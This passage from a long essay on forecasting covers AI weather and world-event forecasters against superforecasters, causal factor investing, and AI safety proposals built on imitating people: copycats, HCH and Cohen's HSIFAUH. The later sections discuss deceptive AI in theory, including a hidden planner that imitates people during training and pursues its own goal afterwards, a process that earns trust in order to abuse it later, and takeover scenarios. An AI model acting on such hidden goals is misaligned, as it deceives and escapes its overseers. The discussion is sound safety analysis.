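Sun and colleagues tested one model and one kind of event, though they expect similar models to behave the same way. Newer systems are much better at forecasting cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which has run live since June 2025. It predicts a storm's path with more than a day's advantage over the best global models, and its strength more accurately than specialised regional models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares three recent AI models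 on 178 cyclones and finds that the versions in live use outperform a leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than across the globe as a whole. These results show that AI can forecast dangerous storms, but neither paper repeats the test of deleting strong storms from the training data, so they don't show whether the newer models could forecast a storm stronger than any they had seen.

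### Causes in economics and investing

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships fitted to past data can stop holding when a government acts on them, because people change their behaviour in response. Suppose prices usually rise by 2% a year and unemployment is 5%, but in years when prices unexpectedly rise by 4%, unemployment falls to 4%. A government might aim for 4% inflation every year to keep unemployment low. Once workers and firms expect 4% inflation, they factor it into wages and prices, and unemployment returns to 5%, because it had fallen only when the inflation was unexpected.

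The Lucas critique also applies to the two shares. If the central bank promised to lend freely whenever private lenders cut back, shortages would end, and each share would fall on 10% of days regardless of the other. A model trained on the old prices would still forecast a 65% chance that B will fall after A does, until enough new data arrived to correct it. Someone who understood the funding could change the forecast on the day of the announcement. The fading of return patterns after publication is a milder example.

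Lucas wanted economists to build their models on things that policy does not change, such as people's preferences. Later economists, including Christopher Sims, replied that governments rarely break completely with their past behaviour, so models fitted to the past often remain useful. Their argument is even stronger for a small investor, whose trades barely affect anyone else.

Factor investing means choosing shares by characteristics such as size or cheapness. In *Causal Factor Investing*, López de Prado argues that nearly all research in the field reports associations without a theory of what causes what, and that its findings are therefore probably false. Some of the patterns are accidents that researchers found by searching too hard. Others are real associations that researchers have misread, and more data will not correct these. *A Protocol for Causal Factor Investing* (López de Prado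 and Zoonekynd, 2025) uses the term "factor mirage" for strategies that look statistically sound but rest on a causal misunderstanding.

One way to create a mirage is to add a variable that improves the fit. Suppose that a company's size has no effect on its return, and that both size and return increase the amount of news coverage it gets that month. Put all three on a common scale, so that

coverage = size + return + noise

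where size, return and noise are independent, each with a variance of 1. A regression of return on size alone correctly finds nothing. Adding coverage gives

return = 0.5 × coverage − 0.5 × size

and raises the R-squared from 0 to 0.5. Size now seems to lower returns, because a small company with as much coverage as a large one has probably had a good month. Statisticians call coverage a collider, since two causes meet in it. ADIA Lab's *The Case for Causal Factor Investing* argues that researchers who choose their models by explanatory power are likely to make such mistakes, which bias their estimates of what each factor earns. López de Prado, in *Causality and Factor Investing*, gives an example using the Barra factors, a commercial set that many investors use.

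The argument is persuasive about explanations of returns, but less so about forecasts. Nobody knows this month's news coverage until the month ends, so a model restricted to earlier information could not use it. A misread association can also be profitable while it lasts, as A's falls were for anyone betting on B. The claim that most findings are probably false also seems too strong, because many published patterns kept earning money after publication, though less than before.

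A causal theory can also be wrong, since it depends on someone drawing the diagram of causes correctly. Experiments would help, but a fund cannot make a company smaller to see how its return changes. Occasionally, something like an experiment happens in the market without anyone arranging it. When a share joins a major index, funds that track the index have to buy it whatever they think of the company, so economists can see how forced buying affects the price.

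## World events: language models against the best human forecasters

World events such as wars and new regulations give forecasters far fewer past cases to learn from than share returns do. There have been only about sixty American presidential elections, for example, and most took place when the country was very different. A narrow model has too little data to train on, so the strongest AI forecasters of world events are general language models. They read the news, look up how often similar things have happened, and reason in words towards a probability, somewhat as a person would.

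Researchers usually compare language models with superforecasters, people who have consistently predicted world events better than other forecasters. The term comes from tournaments that the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped run in the early 2010s. According to the Hindustan Times, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

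Language models were poor at forecasting world events until recently. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in 2023 GPT-4 did no better on live questions than always answering 50%. In 2024 the best models had a Brier score of about 0.122, almost the same as the general public's 0.121, while superforecasters did better, at 0.096. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that models would catch up with superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

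### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test on yes-or-no questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Each round has 500 questions. Software writes half of them, called dataset questions, from regularly updated records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half, called market questions, come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. One market question asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 36 cents, the price implies a chance of about 36%.

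Some questions are much harder than others, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, the market gives it 60%, and it happens. The squared errors are 0.09 and 0.16, so the adjusted score is −0.07. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. The institute then converts the average into an index:

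index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + average squared error of the market))

A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always answers 50% would score about 50.

### What parity means

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that this means the test found no statistically significant difference between them. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Researchers conventionally require a value below 0.05 before claiming a difference.

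Failing to find a difference between two forecasters doesn't show that they are equal, because a small test can miss a real difference. In its caveats, the institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a detailed reanalysis by a pseudonymous writer, gives the figures as of August:

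| Forecaster | Adjusted score on market questions (95% interval) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.022 (−0.040 to −0.006) | 76.6 |
| Median of 39 superforecasters | −0.017 (−0.035 to −0.002) | 75.6 |
| Anyone who copied the market price they saw | +0.008 | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own simple AI models, given the price | not given | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | not given | 51.5 |

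If the errors in the first two scores are independent, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour. That range is wide compared with the superforecasters' 0.017 lead over the market.

The bottom rows show how much the forecasters gained from the market price. ForecastBench gives them the price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and without it the simple models did little better than always answering 50%. Even with the price, most entries would have done better to copy it. Of the 527 that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. Both seem to have added something to the price, but the comparison measures how well they improve on a crowd's forecast, not how well they forecast from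 scratch.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, mostly working alone. They normally discuss questions in teams and update their forecasts, and teams did better in earlier experiments. The AI systems answered different, later questions, and only 57 of the humans' market questions have been settled.

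The index can also change when nobody's forecasts do. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters at 80.3 on market questions and the best AI at 75.8. The superforecasters' index has since fallen by almost five points, although their adjusted score stayed the same. It fell because the markets' average error rose, which lowers the whole scale.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market, but relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s (percent). The superforecasters were right, but their advantage was small, because a forecast of 92% has a squared error of only 0.0064 when the event happens.

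### Professionals against bots

The forecasting website Metaculus ran a more direct comparison between January and April 2026. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, and a team of ten AI systems, or bots, answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus picked the bots by their results on other questions and hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half.

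For questions with a fixed list of answers, the score was

100 × ln(bots' probability for the right answer / professionals' probability for it)

If the bots gave the right answer a probability of 63% and the professionals gave it 70%, the score would be about −10.5. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the bots averaged −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), which means they typically gave the right answer a probability about 1% lower than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025 the average was −20, or about 18% lower. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would not overtake the professionals until mid-2027.

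The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. Pooling probably helped the bots, since the best one alone trailed the professional team by 4.5 points, but adding weaker bots beyond the first ten made the bot team worse.

This match was fairer than ForecastBench in most respects, because both sides answered the same questions at the same time and the professionals could work as they normally do. Its main weakness was the small number of questions.

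The Metaculus Cup, which attracts more attention, runs for about four months. Hundreds of people and bots compete on about fifty questions, such as the future price of oil. They earn points for being close to the right answer and for staying close while the question is open. In September 2026 a bot won for the first time. Other bots came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who is based in Texas, built the winning bot alone. He estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

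A cup is weaker evidence than a controlled match. The people who enter are not necessarily the world's best, and a bot can update its forecasts day and night. Luck also matters a lot. In Metaculus's spring tournament for bots, the top ten averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, and after almost 300 questions the 95% interval around each average was about 8.5 points wide. With fifty questions it would be about 21 points wide, well over three times the gap between the highest and lowest of those averages. The cup's results are about as unstable as this suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* notes that only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and that one of the spring's best bots had dropped to 40th.

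By November, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought AI was at least as good as the top human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should provide better evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* also invites AI systems to compete with people on the same questions next year.

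### How the leading systems work

Most leading systems use language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, with extra software that directs their research. Cassi's software breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model processes their reasoning and produces a final figure.

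Alexander asked a system from the start-up FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. A system from the start-up Preseen estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. The agreement suggests that the systems reason much like skilled people, but nobody will know until 2040 whether any of the forecasts was right.

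Some start-ups also look for better information. Mantic, a British company, gives its system paywalled datasets, and Preseen scores news commentators on their past predictions to decide which ones to use.

*AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, finds that the choice of language model matters most, though good software adds about as much as nine months of progress in the models. Successful developers typically search repeatedly, average several forecasts and correct them using past results. One common correction, Platt scaling, replaces a probability *p* with *p*′, where

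ln(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = *a* · ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*

Developers fit *a* and *b* to questions with known outcomes. If events that a bot forecasts at 80% happen more often than that, the fitted *a* might be 1.5. With *b* at zero, odds of 4 to 1 become 8 to 1, and 80% becomes 89%. In Metaculus's tests, the correction lowered the bots' Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. It is in effect a narrow model with two weights, and a patient person with a record of past forecasts could calculate it by hand.

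Developers can also train the language model itself on past questions, as *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) sets out to do. The model starts from human writing but then learns from how events turned out, so it no longer purely imitates humans.

Questions that have already been settled are a less reliable test. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) used such questions from ForecastBench and reported accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.108 against their 0.111. But information from after the forecast date appeared in 1.65% of the search results. Metaculus's reviewers consider this the most careful of the earlier claims, though they don't accept it as proof of parity.

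### Half an hour against a week

A forecaster who works with Preseen writes in Telling the Future (2026) that an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question, and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans for another. He thinks that its judgement is generally worse than a person's, but that people often rely on judgement because they lack time for a proper analysis.

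If the human forecaster spent a week on each question, fifty questions would take him almost a year, but the cup lasts only four months. The AI system would need 25 hours for all fifty. A bot could win the cup even if he would judge every question at least as well after a week's work.

The same is true of the start-ups' profits. Theo Summer, one of Preseen's founders, used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If each bet increased his money by 5%, reaching that sum would take about 220 successive bets, or roughly one a day. Someone who chose bets equally well but took a week to research each one could make only about 30 in that time, and would finish with about $150.

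Summer's return was also the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it is far from typical of people who bet with AI. When Alexander asked whether he could do it again, Summer said no, because his system had already taken most of the easy money. FutureSearch reported a more ordinary gain of 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are among the quickest to buy these forecasts, presumably because they can act on them immediately.

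If the news stopped while they worked, a human forecaster with unlimited time could make up for most of AI's advantage in speed. They could read every source, learn a language such as Amharic, count how often similar events had happened, and average many separate judgements of their own. They would still need access to the sources, because no amount of thinking would tell them the result of last week's opinion poll. When researchers took the search tool away from AIA Forecaster on live questions, its Brier score became 3.6 times worse.

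Even with unlimited time, people would find it harder to match the practice a model can get. A developer can take a model trained before an election, give it only the news from before the vote, and test new methods on it as often as necessary. People already know who won, so they could practise this way only on obscure events they had never heard of, and somebody would have to supply the records with the outcomes hidden.

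The contest with the professionals shows that AI does not need better judgement to forecast nearly as well as people who have three days per question. It doesn't show how much better those people would do with a year per question. More time might also help the bots. Metaculus compared eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, and the bot that reasoned more scored higher in every pair.

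### Questions where people may still lead

The tests mostly cover forecasts a few weeks or months ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage when forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked.

In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute around late 2025, AI systems also did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election, than on ordinary ones. When Alexander spoke to the institute's researchers in late 2026, they believed that AI had improved but was still behind top superforecasters.

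Even a perfect answer to a conditional question may not help a voter who wants to know what a Democratic win would cause. A weak economy could both help the Democrats win and make the following year worse. Bad years would then be more common after Democratic wins even if the winner had no effect.

A forecaster can correct for this by estimating the chance of a bad year separately for weak and strong economies, then averaging the two estimates with the same weights for both parties. Ten yes-or-no background conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which are tedious for a person to work through but easy for an AI system. The correction works only if the conditions include everything important that affects both the election and the economy.

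Nobody can rerun an election to test what a change would have done, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see the effect directly. Skill at predicting Freeciv may not carry over to real politics.

Human forecasters have no clear advantage over AI forecasters in predicting the progress of AI itself, which both have repeatedly underestimated. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' famous unsolved Millennium Problems that year. Alexander lists this among their failures, though he notes that some experts see all such misses as one large correlated error.

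### How predictable world events are

If professional forecasters are already near the noise ceiling for world events, AI will soon stop improving at forecasting them, and unlimited time would help no one much. The researcher Daniel Reeves thinks this is likely, partly because of a study he co-wrote. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared prediction markets with very simple models on about 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

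The baseline for football assumed that the home team wins 58% of the time. The simple model added the two teams' recent records:

chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's win rate − visitors' win rate) / 2

The researchers converted these chances into predicted winning margins. The baseline for films predicted that each would take $8.1 million in its opening weekend, about the average. The simple model used the number of screens showing each film and the number of web searches for it. The errors below are root mean squared errors, the square root of the average squared error.

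| Method | Football, points in the game | Films, logarithm of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.5 | 1.90 |
| Simple model | 13.7 | 0.69 |
| Prediction market | 13.3 | 0.65 |

The market's error was only 3% smaller than the simple model's for football and 6% smaller for films. For baseball, the two errors were equal to two decimal places. Goel and colleagues conclude that two or three facts capture nearly all the predictive power, and that there may be severe limits to prediction.

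In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that these percentages make the market's contribution look smaller than it was. Knowing how good the two football teams were reduced the error by 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4, making the total reduction 50% larger. Squared errors support him, since the simple model explains about 11% of the variation in winning margins compared with the baseline, and the market about 16%. Sports leagues also try to keep teams evenly matched, so football is a poor guide to how predictable wars are.

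His reply is less convincing on films, where he suggests that a 6% improvement is better than it sounds because the scale is logarithmic. An error of 0.69 on that scale means being wrong by a factor of about 2.0, and an error of 0.65 means a factor of about 1.9, so the market hardly improved on the model. The model did have some human help, though, because it used the number of screens showing each film, which cinemas decide partly by guessing how many people will come.

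Alexander also compares forecasters with someone who always answers 50%. Football markets beat that baseline by about 0.04 in Brier score, while Metaculus's professionals beat it by 0.13 on world events. Part of the professionals' lead is easy to get. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament turned out to be "no", so always answering 33% would have gained about 0.03. Other questions have nearly certain answers, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month. The professionals' larger lead shows that world events are easier to predict than football, but not how much better the forecasts could get.

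He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%. He makes rough comparisons on a scale where professionals score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. AI would reach 56 if it improved on people by as much as markets improved on the simple models. It would reach 65 if it improved on Samotsvety, a leading forecasting team, by as much as Samotsvety says it improved on earlier superforecasters. These figures are analogies, not measurements, and he estimated several points on the scale himself.

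Chaos in the atmosphere makes weather forecasts worthless after about 15 days, but nobody has a similar figure for politics. Even if AI systems stop improving just above the level of the professionals, they may not have reached the limit of what can be predicted, because they all read much the same news and could all be missing the same things.

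## Systems built to imitate a patient human

Training a forecasting system on how events turned out rewards any method that predicts well, including reasoning that nobody would follow or approve of. Some AI safety researchers would prefer a system that does only what a person would do. They hope to make it capable enough by having it imitate a person with far more time or help than any real person has.

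Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, describes the simplest such system in *Against mimicry*. His "copycat" predicts what its user would do in its place and does that. He imagines the user operating the machine by remote control, so that both produce the same kind of output and can be compared exactly. A copycat is attractive because it never does anything its user wouldn't do, such as plotting to seize power if the user would not.

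Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an AI trained to imitate people is unlikely to cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. A system that did both would be easy to tell apart from a person, so training that rewards accurate imitation discourages this behaviour.

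Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary. One is that "make as much money as possible" is simpler to state than "make money the way this trader would", so a program that favours simple explanations might settle on the simpler goal and pursue it with more than human skill. They reply that the two explanations predict different behaviour, and that the data count against the simpler one because no trader in the records ever took over the world to secure a profit. Another argument is that the network might contain a hidden planner that imitates people during training and pursues its own goal afterwards. They reply that some other part of the network would have to produce the actual imitation, so the planner would add nothing to accuracy and training would tend to gradually remove it. They admit that this last point is not conclusive.

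David Krueger, who proposed the argument about simple goals, also worries that, during training, a network might learn to plan effectively before it learns to plan with human limits, and would be dangerous in between. Cohen answers that people would use only the finished system. The arguments on both sides are theoretical and mostly concern a system that imitates people well.

### When the machine cannot copy the person

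Christiano himself thinks the copycat is seriously flawed, because real machines are much better than people at some things and much worse at others. In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person builds the stack in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials, and in the other 5% it collapses at the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds, and it can fail almost exactly as the person does.

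If the robot stacks slowly every time, it never matches anything the person did, whereas if it knocks the stack over every time, it matches 5% of the person's trials. Several natural measures of similarity therefore favour a robot that always fails, even though the teacher wants a slow, successful stack. Similarly, if a system that imitates a share analyst can reproduce her hurried guesses but not her careful reading of a company's accounts, some training methods would teach it to guess.

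Christiano offers a partial remedy in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The person, Hugh, performs the task in a way that the machine, Arthur, can copy. A program called Eva looks at the results and guesses which came from Hugh. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur while still always completing the task, so in the example he would learn to stack slowly. Eva can tell success from failure, so once it can no longer tell Arthur's results from Hugh's, Arthur must be completing the task too.

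Imitation works only where the human's and the machine's abilities overlap. If Hugh, the human, can move only by walking and Arthur, the machine, only by crawling, Arthur never learns to cross the room by imitating Hugh. Similarly, a machine that imitated Hugh's predictions of share returns would miss any pattern that it could use but he could not, and those patterns might give a narrow model its advantage.

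### A person who consults copies

A designer who wants to imitate a person with unlimited time has no recorded answers to train on. The post *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018; first published in 2016) suggests a way round this. Hugh has one day to answer a question, and he may ask a machine other questions. The machine answers each of them exactly as Hugh would if he had a day and the same machine. So Hugh can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

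For example, Hugh might have to estimate the return on a company's shares next month. He asks one copy how much of the company's debt falls due this year, and another how similar companies did after past rises in interest rates. The second copy splits the past into decades and asks a separate copy about each. The questions get smaller at each level until a copy can answer from a page of figures. If every copy passed the question on unchanged, nobody would ever answer it. Readers also pointed out that circular questions could have several consistent answers, including absurd ones that each copy repeats because the next copy said so.

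Perfect copies don't exist, so a real system would use predictions of Hugh instead. A developer could record Hugh's answers to many questions and train a program to predict them. Hugh would then answer more questions with that program's help, and the developer would train a new program to predict those answers. After many rounds, the program would approximate a deep tree of copies, although no recording lasted more than a day.

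Christiano calls HCH the best way he knows to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", but he is much less sure that it would perform well. Such a system can never be more capable than the prediction algorithm inside it, and Christiano suspects it would usually be less so. A fund with a good prediction algorithm could train it on Hugh's answers about shares or directly on returns.

### Do many short days add up to a long life?

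Supporters often describe HCH as roughly equivalent to one person thinking for a very long time. For example, a person choosing where to buy a house would, with enough time, visit every neighbourhood in every city and check the prices, the safety and the local shops. Many copies of that person could instead check one feature of one neighbourhood each, and other copies could combine the reports. Critics reply that this assumes the problem splits into small pieces. Supporters accept this and concede that nobody knows how many problems split so neatly. They add that safety requires only the weaker claim that a large team of non-experts could do as well as an expert.

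*Epistemology of HCH* suggests that people talk past each other because they use HCH in three ways: as the ideal of good judgement, as a rough plan for building a safe system, or as a model of computation like a Turing machine. An objection to one of these may not affect the others. For example, a benevolent copy of the human who received a dull question might decide that the world would benefit more from a cure for cancer, and write about that instead of answering. This is a problem for HCH as the ideal of good judgement, but it has little bearing on how much a tree of copies can calculate.

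A reader asked Christiano what a ten-level tree could do if each copy had one day and could ask ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion copies, who together do about 3 million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could get from knowing no calculus to something like general relativity, at least if copies could refer to long documents without reading them in full. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

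Counting and averaging can be divided perfectly among copies, so a tree of them could sort thirty years of share returns in any way that somebody thought of. If all 1.1 billion copies did arithmetic for 24 hours, at ten seconds per operation, they would complete about 10¹³ operations. Training the million-parameter network described earlier takes 6 × 10¹³, so adding an eleventh level to the tree would provide enough copies to do it in that time, if the work could be divided perfectly. But the copies would just be carrying out the training by hand, and the tree would be no safer than the model, because nobody in it would understand what the forecasts were based on.

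Skills that grow through practice are harder to divide among copies. A Go professional develops a feel for a position over years of games, and no copy lives long enough to do that. A copy can pass on only what it can write down. It would have time in its day for the 15-minute lesson about men's and women's eyes, but the rest of what the best network detected may be impossible to teach in any lesson.

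*Epistemology of HCH* also describes experiments by Ought, a research organisation that tried to build small versions of HCH with real people. In one, participants evaluated claims about film reviews, each seeing only one step of the argument. Such experiments are a sensible way to find out which problems can be divided, but judging a claim about a film review is very different from finding a faint pattern in a million cases.

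### Calling in people when the program is unsure

Michael Cohen, Hutter's co-author, has proposed a simpler imitator. A household of willing people uses a computer that shows them messages, images and files and records everything they type. A program learns to predict their keystrokes and then acts on its predictions. Cohen calls it HSIFAUH, for "Humans Stepping In For An Uncertain HSIFAUH", because the people take over whenever its predictions are too uncertain.

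The program keeps many possible explanations of the household's behaviour and gives each one a probability. Before each action, it calculates how much it would expect to learn by watching the real people act. Write *w*ᵢ for the probability of explanation *i*, *P*ᵢ for the probabilities that this explanation gives to each possible action, and *P̄* for the average of these predictions, weighted by *w*ᵢ. The expected information gain is

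Σ *w*ᵢ · KL(*P*ᵢ ‖ *P̄*)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they are identical and can never be negative. If the gain is above a threshold ε, the program calls in the household.

Two explanations of an investor in the household might differ on how often she buys after a profit warning, with one giving 90% and the other 10%. If both are equally likely, the program's average prediction is 50%, and it would gain 0.53 bits by watching her. After many observations, the first explanation might have a probability of 99%. The average prediction is then 89%, and the gain is only 0.025 bits. With a threshold of 0.05 bits, the program would call her in at the start but act by itself later.

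When the sum is below ε, the rule guarantees that the program's prediction is within ε / *w* of the truth, where *w* is the probability it gives to the true explanation. This is because no term in the sum is negative, so the term for the true explanation must also be below ε. The bound is about ε when *w* is 99%, but 100ε when *w* is 1%, and there is no guarantee if the true explanation is not on the list. Practical systems would have to approximate the calculation. Cohen thinks that errors in the approximation would only waste people's time, but a program that underestimated its own uncertainty would fail to call them when it should.

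The program would run much faster than a person, so the household couldn't read everything it had done since their last turn. They might see the last hundred entries and some notes. An accurate imitation of these people would therefore remember very little between sittings and rely on notes, much like Turing's worker. It could still study thirty years of share returns, but could build on earlier insights only if it had written them down.

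### What imitation costs

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has debated these proposals with Cohen and Christiano, doubts that imitators can compete with systems that learn a task directly. A program that imitates a chess player has to model the person, including the habits and stray memories that affect the player's moves, while an ordinary chess program doesn't. Nobody knows which of these details are safe to leave out, so the imitator may use much of its data and computing power on things that have nothing to do with chess.

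Cohen replies that the imitator only has to predict people in the situations they will face, and that small errors about their quirks are harmless. He also argues that a system able to take over the world would have to model people's strategic thinking just as well, so it would need at least as much training. These points fairly answer his question of whether careful developers could build a useful imitator before reckless ones built something dangerous. They don't show that an imitator could compete with a narrow model that predicts share returns, which needs only the figures and the outcomes. Cohen accepts that direct methods need far less data for tasks such as chess.

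Dai's other objection is that an imitator models its target only indirectly, through its model of another person's mind. His example is phishing, or tricking someone into giving up a password. A system that models the victim directly can test many messages on its model and pick the most convincing. An imitator models a person who has a rough idea of the victim, so even a perfect imitation is limited by the accuracy of that idea. Similarly, a perfect imitation of an analyst reproduces what the analyst would say about a share, even if the available figures support a better prediction. Averaging out inconsistency can make the imitation slightly better than the original, as it did with Goldberg's models of clinicians, but it cannot add a pattern that the analyst never used. Cohen agrees that the direct system would do much better at such tasks.

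Dai suggested combining the two approaches, and Cohen agreed it was possible. The household could have a second computer running a separate predictor trained on whatever the task requires, such as an ordinary narrow model for share returns. The imitated people would read its forecasts and decide what to do with them.

This would close most of the gap in accuracy, since people who trusted the narrow model could repeat its forecasts. How safe the system remains depends on what they use the tool for. If it forecasts next month's returns, the household can check it every month, limit the size of each bet and stop using it if its forecasts get worse. People still make the decisions, and a bad forecast costs a known amount of money. If the tool recommends plans whose results will not be clear for years, people who follow its advice have in effect handed over the decision. The imitator still does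 only what its user would do, but that now includes much of what a reliable adviser suggests. Cohen and Hutter's argument also becomes weaker, because it relies on what people did in the past, when nobody had an adviser like this.

Even a tool that only makes forecasts could cause trouble if its forecasts affect the outcome. If a widely trusted tool forecasts that a share will fall, people may sell the share and make the forecast come true. Training would then reward the tool for forecasts that cause their own success. Dai and Christiano both describe a remedy in which nobody sees the forecast on randomly chosen occasions, and developers train the tool only on those occasions. Training then doesn't reward the tool for influencing its readers, although developers have to leave some forecasts unused to get the training data.

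### Matching everything a model has found

People in an HCH tree might be able to work out for themselves whatever a tool had found, instead of relying on a tool they don't understand. Christiano calls this property universality and tries to define it in *Towards formalizing universality*. Roughly, HCH is universal if, for any computation, a slightly larger tree of copies has better-informed beliefs than any beliefs we could attribute to the computation.

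Finding out what HCH believes is easy, because we can ask it. A narrow model answers only one kind of question, so we have to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. If a chess program keeps giving up pawns to move its pieces out faster, for example, it acts as if speed were worth more than pawns. Christiano then imagines an observer who can see both sets of beliefs. HCH dominates the model if

E[*X* | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[*X*] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

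for every quantity *X* and every simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Here E is the observer's own expectation, E₁ is HCH's and E₂ is the model's. In words, the observer always goes along with HCH, even after learning what the model predicts.

Suppose HCH predicts that a share will return 1% next month and the narrow model predicts 3%. If HCH has missed nothing useful, an observer who sees both predictions should still expect 1%. HCH fails this test if the two track records justify moving to 2%. Earnings analysts fail it, because combining their forecasts with public figures made the forecasts more accurate.

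HCH cannot pass the test by ignoring methods it doesn't understand. A program might search through millions of simple rules, keep the one that best predicts past returns, and apply it to next month. The rule's record is a good reason to trust it, even if nobody knows why it works. The copies of the human in HCH can match the program in easy cases, where the rule turns out to be a short chain of deductions from a few assumptions, because they can check those assumptions against the same records and then follow the deductions.

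In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu considers the hard case of Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of which came to him in flashes of insight. A friend once read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. When the friend asked how he did it, Ramanujan said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and had then asked himself which one.

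Checking the answer is easy. The street has 288 houses, the house is number 204, and the numbers on each side add up to 20,706. A patient person could find it by trying all 451 possible streets. But Zhu sees no reason to think that explicit reasoning in small steps would have produced Ramanujan's general solution, or his other results. Mathematicians have proved nearly all of his claims, yet as far as Zhu knows nobody since has reasoned as he did. If a theorem-proving program worked the way Ramanujan did, HCH might be able to verify its theorems but not discover them.

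Supporters reply that HCH can use an intuition simply because it works. If a process has produced thousands of true theorems, the copies can reasonably trust its next one. They need to know more only when the process contains information that its checkable results don't reveal. The worst case is a process that gives true answers to earn trust it intends to abuse later, since its record would look perfect until then. The reply seems adequate for monthly share returns, where the outcomes soon show whether the forecasts were good, but it is weaker for predictions that nobody can check in time.

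Dai objects that working out how a successful program works may take too much computation. Christiano hopes that HCH would need only a fixed multiple of the computation the program uses. If the program takes 2 million operations to make one forecast and the multiple is ten, HCH would need 20 million. But understanding a tangled program may require new theory, and the computation needed could grow much faster than the program's size. If it grew with the square, HCH would need 4 × 10¹² operations, 2 million times as many as the program uses. No one has measured how fast it grows. The retina studies are not encouraging, since the researchers could explain only part of what networks much smaller than today's had detected.

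He adds that if people had to understand every change that training made to a model, they would in effect be programming it by hand, one small change at a time. This would be slow, and hand-written programs have not matched machine learning on tasks such as recognising images.

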